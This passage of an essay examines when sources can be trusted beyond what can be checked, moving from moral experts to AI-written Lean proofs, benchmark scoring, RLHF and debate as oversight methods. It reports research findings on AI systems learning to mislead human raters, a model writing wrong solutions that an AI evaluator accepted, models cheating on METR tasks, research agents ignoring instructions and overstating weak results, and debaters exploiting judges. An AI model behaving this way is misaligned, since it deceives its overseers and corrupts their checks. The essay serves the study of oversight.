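The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are useless as advisers, because novices can't identify them and other experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice in ethics, and that even experts need advice. He imagines someone who generally has good moral judgement but keeps making jokes that turn out to be racially offensive. This person has a friend, Jed, whose judgement seems sound on the moral questions they both understand. When Jed says the person's planned Halloween costume is offensive, the person doesn't see why but chooses another.

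This is the Galilean strategy within ethics, and it also needs the continuity premise. Someone who grew up in the same place as Jed's friend and shared his blind spot would also agree with him on everything else. So the friend needs a reason beyond agreement to think Jed sees what he misses, such as Jed's record of warning him about jokes that then hurt people.

Nguyen adds that people can recognise advisers who understand a subject better than they do. If an adviser's arguments keep changing someone's mind, that person has reason to think the adviser knows more. But the person judges those arguments with the same ability that needs correcting. Someone with roughly sound moral views can improve them this way, while a racist will probably choose advisers who make him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. The simulated hearers who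 judged sources by their own beliefs had a similar problem, but they could have escaped it by looking at outcomes.

People with different moral views will also choose different experts, so they can't use experts to settle their disputes. Sarah McGrath observed in 2008 that ethics has no equivalent of an eye exam to determine whose moral vision is good. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* extends the problem to religion and politics, where people often disagree about who the experts are as much as about the questions themselves. Battersby's *Appeals to Authority* notes that people even disagree about how to verify a moral judgement and whether moral knowledge exists.

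This may help explain why taking a moral view on someone else's word seems odd, as McGrath has also pointed out. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie, an expert on the matter, whether eating meat is wrong. Maggie says it is, and Melanie adopts this view without asking for any arguments. Most people would find this stranger than taking a mechanic's word about an engine. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better placed to know. If so, the lack of checks is at least part of the trouble, since a check would show Melanie that Maggie is better placed. Battersby gives a different reason, that people remain responsible for their own moral decisions. Even a perfect test of moral expertise wouldn't change that, but it would make expert advice much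 more useful to the person deciding.

### Partial checks in ethics and religion

Hearers can still check whether a moral adviser is consistent. An adviser who condemns a lie in one case and excuses it in another that is alike in every relevant way must be wrong about one of them. But consistency is weaker support here than it was for Jupiter's moons. A flawed lens is very unlikely to produce specks that obey Kepler's law, whereas a person can easily build a consistent system on a terrible premise. Phillips (2020), reviewing *Moral Knowledge*, retells McGrath's example of someone whose starting judgements include a duty to kill at random now and then. Reasoning carefully from those judgements may make the person's views consistent without making them justified.

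Many moral claims also rest on facts. If an adviser defends the death penalty because it deters murder, researchers can study whether it does. McGrath argues that facts can also count against a moral claim less directly. Suppose someone believes that some behaviour is seriously wrong, and that a friend is too decent to do anything seriously wrong regularly. On learning that the friend often behaves this way, the person may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive but notes that the fact counts against the claim only given the assumption about the friend. As with the frost and the thermometer, the person has to decide how much to doubt each belief, and here both beliefs involve a moral judgement.

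Hearers can also test an adviser on moral questions that now seem settled, such as whether slavery is unjust. McGrath warns that countless people who understood the claim that slavery is unjust would once have found it obviously false. Using the same test, they would have rejected an adviser who condemned slavery. An adviser today can also pass by repeating what nearly everyone believes. The test would be harder to pass if hearers asked whether the adviser's principles would have condemned slavery when most people accepted it.

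Religious sources make checkable claims too. Archaeologists may confirm a sacred text's account of a siege, which suggests that its author was careful or had good informants. But a careful author who knew nothing about an afterlife would have described the siege just as well, so the account is little evidence for what the text says about life after death. But a teacher who claims to get everything from one revelation, including dated predictions, supplies the continuity premise. If the predictions fail, hearers have a reason to doubt the rest, and if many precise and unlikely ones came true, hearers would have some reason to believe it. Croesus reasoned this way when he tested Delphi before asking about the war.

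### When it is reasonable to extend trust

The best reason to extend trust is an explanation of the source's success that also applies to the questions nobody can check. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon is left in a piece of wood. Chemists tested it on ancient Egyptian wood of known age, then used it on wood with no written history. This was reasonable because the carbon decays at the same rate in all wood, but they had also assumed that the air always contained the same proportion of it. Tree rings later showed that this assumption was false and some of the older dates were centuries too recent. It therefore helps to list everything a source's success depends on and ask whether each item still holds for the uncheckable questions.

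The hearer should also check whether errors cluster near the boundary between checkable and uncheckable claims. Suppose the client's audit of 300 roofs finds three errors, all among the twenty houses with the smallest hatches. The firm is then wrong 15 per cent of the time where its surveyors could see least, and it will probably do even worse on sealed roofs. If the errors are unrelated to hatch size, the client has less reason to worry, though accuracy may still drop sharply when there is no hatch.

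People, unlike telescopes, may also behave differently when they know nobody can check. A garage may be honest about the tyres, which the customer can see, and dishonest about the gearbox. An explanation of the source's skill doesn't rule this out, so the hearer also needs a reason to think the source has the same motives on both kinds of question, or some way to test it on questions it wrongly believes nobody can check.

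Suppose the client finds photographs of the beams in five of the sealed roofs, taken before builders closed them up, and the firm doesn't know he has them. A firm that is 99 per cent accurate on sealed roofs is about twelve times as likely to be right about all five as one that is 60 per cent accurate. If the client had thought the two accuracy rates equally likely, and the firm was right about all five, he would now expect about 96 per cent accuracy on the other sealed roofs instead of 80. He would learn more about the sealed roofs from those five photographs than from checking all 9,000 unsealed ones, as long as the photographed roofs were no easier to judge than the other sealed roofs.

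## What do checks on AI systems show?

A computer can check some of an AI system's claims in hours. Other claims take experts days to judge, and the experts may still disagree. The strictest checks are on mathematical proofs.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can state a theorem and write its proof as code for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results, so the AI that wrote it doesn't need to be reliable. The reader still has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom or on "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved.

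A proof can therefore be trustworthy even if nobody has followed it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its AI system, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

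Few people had expected this so soon. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had put the chance that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent. But a check like this can overcome strong doubt. Suppose a hearer thinks a newly announced proof has one chance in 1,000 of being right, and that all the checkers would have one chance in a million of accepting it if it were wrong. After they all accept it, the hearer should be about 99.9 per cent sure that it is right.

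### What did the computer check?

The kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives, which may not be what people meant. If a careless translator writes a theorem about "every whole number greater than 3 and less than 2", Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about such numbers, because there aren't any. So somebody has to read the statement. The leaderboard of hard problems on Lean's website works this way. New problems go through a careful review, and a program verifies the solutions.

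Reading the statement can be the hardest part of the check, though it is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits in a sentence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved half of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied, though its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

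Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a fierce critic of the announcement, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves the wrong thing. Under the official description of the problem, "weak existence" counts as a solution only if the solver also establishes further properties, and Woit says OpenAI has shown only weak existence. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". A proof checker can confirm that every line of the code is valid, but it cannot settle whether the code proves what the official description requires.

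The code also has to match the written paper to support its claims. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI presented an AI-generated proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). It published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they differ.

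A user gave the model GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof was wrong because it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model corrected the factors and produced a different proof, which Lean accepted. The user could easily have taken Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the faulty proof.

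Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes, although there the paper may be right. One of its lemmas, or intermediate results, bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they show to be harder than any computational problem. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't stop a person from checking a particular translation.

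They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in the paper can't, because the computer never checked that lemma.

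Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the proof was correct, but said they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported in October that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

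### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

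Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found seven of interest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only one of these seven had a Lean proof.

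The number of failed attempts affects how far the unverified results can be trusted. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model solved 300 of them and wrote convincing but false proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700, there would be 74 false proofs, and about one in five of the proofs that looked right would be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failures make no difference to a proof that Lean has accepted, because a valid proof, unlike the stock tipster's perfect record, is just as good however many other attempts failed.

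AI systems have produced convincing false proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently gave proofs for all ten, and two held up under expert review. Newer models are far better at mathematics and probably fail much less often. But readers of an unverified proof still have to check it, as the First Proof experts did.

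Lean also can't check whether a result is new. OpenAI said that ten results it published in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, answered questions that had seen no progress for at least ten years. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Nor can Lean check how a model found its proof. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every October manuscript from a single prompt. Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others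 can use the model and repeat the results.

### Forecasts go out of date

Anyone can score an AI system's forecasts with the Brier score once the outcomes are known. The wait for outcomes is a bigger problem with AI systems than with human forecasters, because developers replace their models so often. If a question takes a year to resolve and a new model appears every few months, the track record will always belong to an older model. The new model may well be better, but a hearer who trusts it because of that record is relying on a different source's forecasts.

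Testing the new model on last year's events would avoid the wait, but its training data may include the outcomes. A correct answer could then come from recall rather than prediction. Questions that resolve within a week reduce this risk, but they test only short-range forecasts.

### Why models guess

Answers to questions about established facts can be checked without waiting, because the correct answer already exists. The first example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is a question about Kalai's birthday. The researchers told the model DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

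Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the number that appear once indicates how many others never appeared at all. The prediction assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those in the text, which this kind of training encourages. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

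In the second stage, developers could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with made-up facts.

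They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For t = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but by its own formula it should be 3.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets 8 right.

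| Confidence required | Penalty for an error | Score of the cautious model | Score of the guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75 per cent | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 60 | −220 |

The guessing model scores better on an ordinary benchmark, although it gave 32 false answers and the cautious model gave none. A developer who wanted to top the rankings would choose the guessing model.

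The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how many of the false answers people see result from it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove that preference. Developers willing to accept a lower score can train a model to abstain without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

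A hearer could cope with guesses if the model marked them. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) measured whether models do this without being asked. The models gave 75.3 per cent of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "probably". They hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so a hedge is evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

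The absence of a hedge is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. The figures imply that about 44 per cent of all the answers were wrong. The share was 64 per cent among answers with a hedge and 40 per cent among those without one. A hearer who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors. The study also scored how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, and the result was 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

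Some of the questions left out information the model needed, such as which person or place the question was about. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time. They mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 such answers. The study looked only at wording, so a model might do better if asked to give its confidence as a percentage. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after the second, which made the model more useful.

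### Errors in the tests

All these scores depend on the test marking answers correctly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Anyone who compared models on the old version was relying partly on a faulty answer key.

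In 2026, OpenAI audited two benchmarks of programming skill, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In both, a model must fix faults in real software, and tests then check the repaired code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems were 27.6 per cent of the whole set, so roughly one problem in six had this flaw. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model that remembered the expected solution could pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

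OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since models would usually pass those. To find lenient tests, an auditor would also need to examine problems that models usually passed.

Even when a test is sound, the evaluator has to decide how to score cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

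Either choice can be defended. If a model can reach the required result only by cheating, a user who wants the work done should count the run as a failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and it has said that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who saw only one of the two figures could be wrong about the model's ability by a factor of about 25, even if METR's arithmetic was correct.

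### Research that only experts can judge

Most research has no answer key, so developers have tested AI systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, think this is a weak check. They cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. AI-written papers are also easy to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes, as the tipster did.

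Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an AI agent, a system that can run programs and carry out a long task by itself. The agent, which used Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits for experiments. It also had web access, but it couldn't look up the answer because the original paper was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

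The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. The reviewers gave one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1, and were confident in their verdicts. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They also ignored plain instructions, such as limits on paper length. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

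The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still consider the papers unambiguously poor. The broken length limits and unspent budgets support that judgment because anyone can confirm them without knowing the field.

The small number of papers is a harder limitation to overcome. Each review takes experts days, so the team could study only two. By the method used for the roof audit, no successes in two attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 78 per cent. A rate that high is hard to believe for these agents, because their logs show the same mistakes again and again. The logs are weaker evidence about the stronger models that developers have released since, which the team plans to test on more papers.

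The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems. Over dozens of revisions, those reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The AI reviews reached the same verdict as the human reviewers, but that doesn't show they could have replaced days of expert work. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have reached the same verdict, and neither project produced a good paper to test the AI reviews on.

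## Can people judge AI answers that are beyond their own competence?

The researchers who reviewed the AI agents' papers had worked on the same questions for months. Most people who ask an AI system a hard question know far less about the subject. Developers also use people's judgments of answers to train these systems, so mistaken judgments can affect what the systems learn to write.

### How training on approval works

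In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. They can't judge the huge number of answers that training requires, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is about

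1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If three in four people prefer A to B, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The AI system then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

The formula has no term for truth. Truth affects the scores only through the raters who compared the answers. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of right answers, 30 per cent of plainly wrong ones and 85 per cent of wrong ones that include an invented quotation. Training will make plainly wrong answers rarer, so the system will seem to improve. But once it happens to invent a quotation, training will favour that answer over a right one. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no wish to deceive. If the raters looked up every quotation, the same process would discourage inventing them.

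### Did approval training make errors harder to spot?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

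They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
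| Passages, reward from similar judgements | 41.0 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 46.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
| Programs | 29.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

After training, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. If readers accepted 80 per cent of right answers both before and after training, those in the first row were about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one before training, and only about 1.2 times as likely afterwards. The trained passage model invented more convincing evidence, and the other model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests.

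In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. They found that during training the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could not reward answers for being correct. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

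In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team said that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts, and that real raters don't have time to read long articles. Even if so, the original experiment shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, not what RLHF usually does. The result was fragile even with shortened texts. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, its accuracy was little better than chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

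An AI judge can be misled too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when an AI evaluator judged its solutions correct. The model's accuracy rose at first but later dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the right answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the drop.

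### Why persuasiveness is no evidence of truth

AI systems can now be more convincing than people who argue professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after they discussed it by text with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000.

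The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the AI's effect was still larger than the humans'. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

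The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

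A persuader assigned a side will argue for it whether or not it is right. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. If the AI could have converted just as many people to the opposite view, their conversion is no evidence that the proposal is right (a likelihood ratio of 1). True claims may sometimes be easier to defend, which would make persuasion weak evidence, but these listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. A listener can still learn from the conversation by looking up a few of its 37 claims.

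### Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People could supervise AI systems that know more than they do if checking an answer is generally much easier than producing one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Jan Leike, who has led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic, think it generally is. Leike points out that computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and that employers can judge a job in less time than it takes to do it. Christiano adds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often expose a fraud with far less effort than it took to commit.

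John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects that the examples from computer science come from a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano replies that this only makes borderline cases hard. Someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller one, and someone who asks for a program that stops can likewise reject any program he can't follow. But someone who rejects every answer he can't follow also loses the expert answers he most needs.

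Wentworth's best-known example is a portable air conditioner with one hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through other gaps. Buyers feel cool air and give it good reviews, without learning how much better a two-hose model would have worked. Christiano disputed how large the difference was. Similarly, a software customer can see that an app runs but not whether it has a security hole.

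Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people couldn't safely check any AI plan powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe, because they couldn't foresee all the consequences that the AI could. He also thinks that long-running disagreements among alignment researchers show how badly people judge proposals in that field.

These examples differ mainly in whether the judge can see what matters. A football fan sees the score, but the buyer of an air conditioner is much like the garage customer who never learns whether a smaller repair would have been enough. Checking can also become harder as systems improve. In tests with fourteen open models and GPT-4o, AI checkers detected weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. So even if checking work is usually easier than producing it, it may still be too hard for a particular judge.

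The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates kinds of research by how well people can evaluate them. He is most optimistic about work that experiments or formal methods can test. He hopes that AI systems can do much of this work and that it will help people automate the rest, which he calls conceptual research. Anthropic made a similar choice in August 2026, when it tested automated alignment research on problems with public benchmarks, such as deception. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed, AI systems doing honest research could still produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments.

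### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Training would reward the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, because an opponent can direct the argument to the weakest step, and the judge then has to settle only that step.

In early experiments, debate helped judges much more when the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't see than when the judges could see everything. So some of the benefit came from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than from helping them check claims better.

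In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming or visual logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the full problem judged it. In three of five sets of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than when the solver argued alone, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

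In the other two sets, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and debate didn't help. The judges also checked much less after a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection as testimony instead of testing it. Five sets are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the results suggest that a critic helps by giving the judge something to check.

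People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading a debate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but these percentages appear to come from only 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than chance. Groups of judges using weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

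Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, although that drop could be due to chance. The debaters also had only about 100 words per turn, which may have protected the human judges from the large number of claims that made Hackenburg's AI systems so persuasive.

Carro and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. People gained nothing from that adviser, but an AI system normally gives users its best answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate works better than simply consulting a strong model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) made that tougher comparison. None of the aids it tested for human judges beat consulting a strong model, and its researchers knew of no public test in which any such aid had.

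The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a correctly performed check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 20 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one check at most 30 per cent of the time, and five independent checks at most about once in 400 times. But if the person misunderstands the subject and makes the same mistake in every check, the extra checks may not help.

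Training on debates could also teach systems to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

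Developers can instead train a system to explain its answers clearly enough for a weaker checker to follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a small model could check. They also trained the prover to play a "sneaky" role, trying to get wrong solutions accepted, so that the small model would learn to catch them. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately.

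The helpful solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only to be right, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translations became more readable without losing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people judge them more accurately.

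That measurement matters because readable prose can make a wrong solution more convincing. The translator also has to keep any mistakes in the original, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do when it translated a user's faulty proof into Lean.

### Do the answers agree with one another?

Someone who can't check any single answer can still look for contradictions between answers. If a system gives a candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and her only rival a 55 per cent chance, at least one figure is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested a chess engine far stronger than any human this way. The engine sometimes gave very different chances of winning for positions that were equivalent under the rules, so they could tell it had made a mistake even though they couldn't play nearly as well.

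Developers can also use consistency in training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and other colleagues had a model label many examples so that the labels were consistent with one another, then trained it on those labels. On several tasks, including judging solutions to mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. But it failed to teach the model an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method can bring out patterns the model already recognises, but the most consistent patterns may not be the ones people want.

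A system with a consistent misconception will also pass consistency tests. If a reliable system passes such a test 99 per cent of the time and a consistently mistaken one passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass favours the reliable system by only 1.04 to 1, while a failure favours the mistaken one by 5 to 1. Failing a consistency test is therefore much stronger evidence against an answer than passing is in its favour.

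### Training on easy questions

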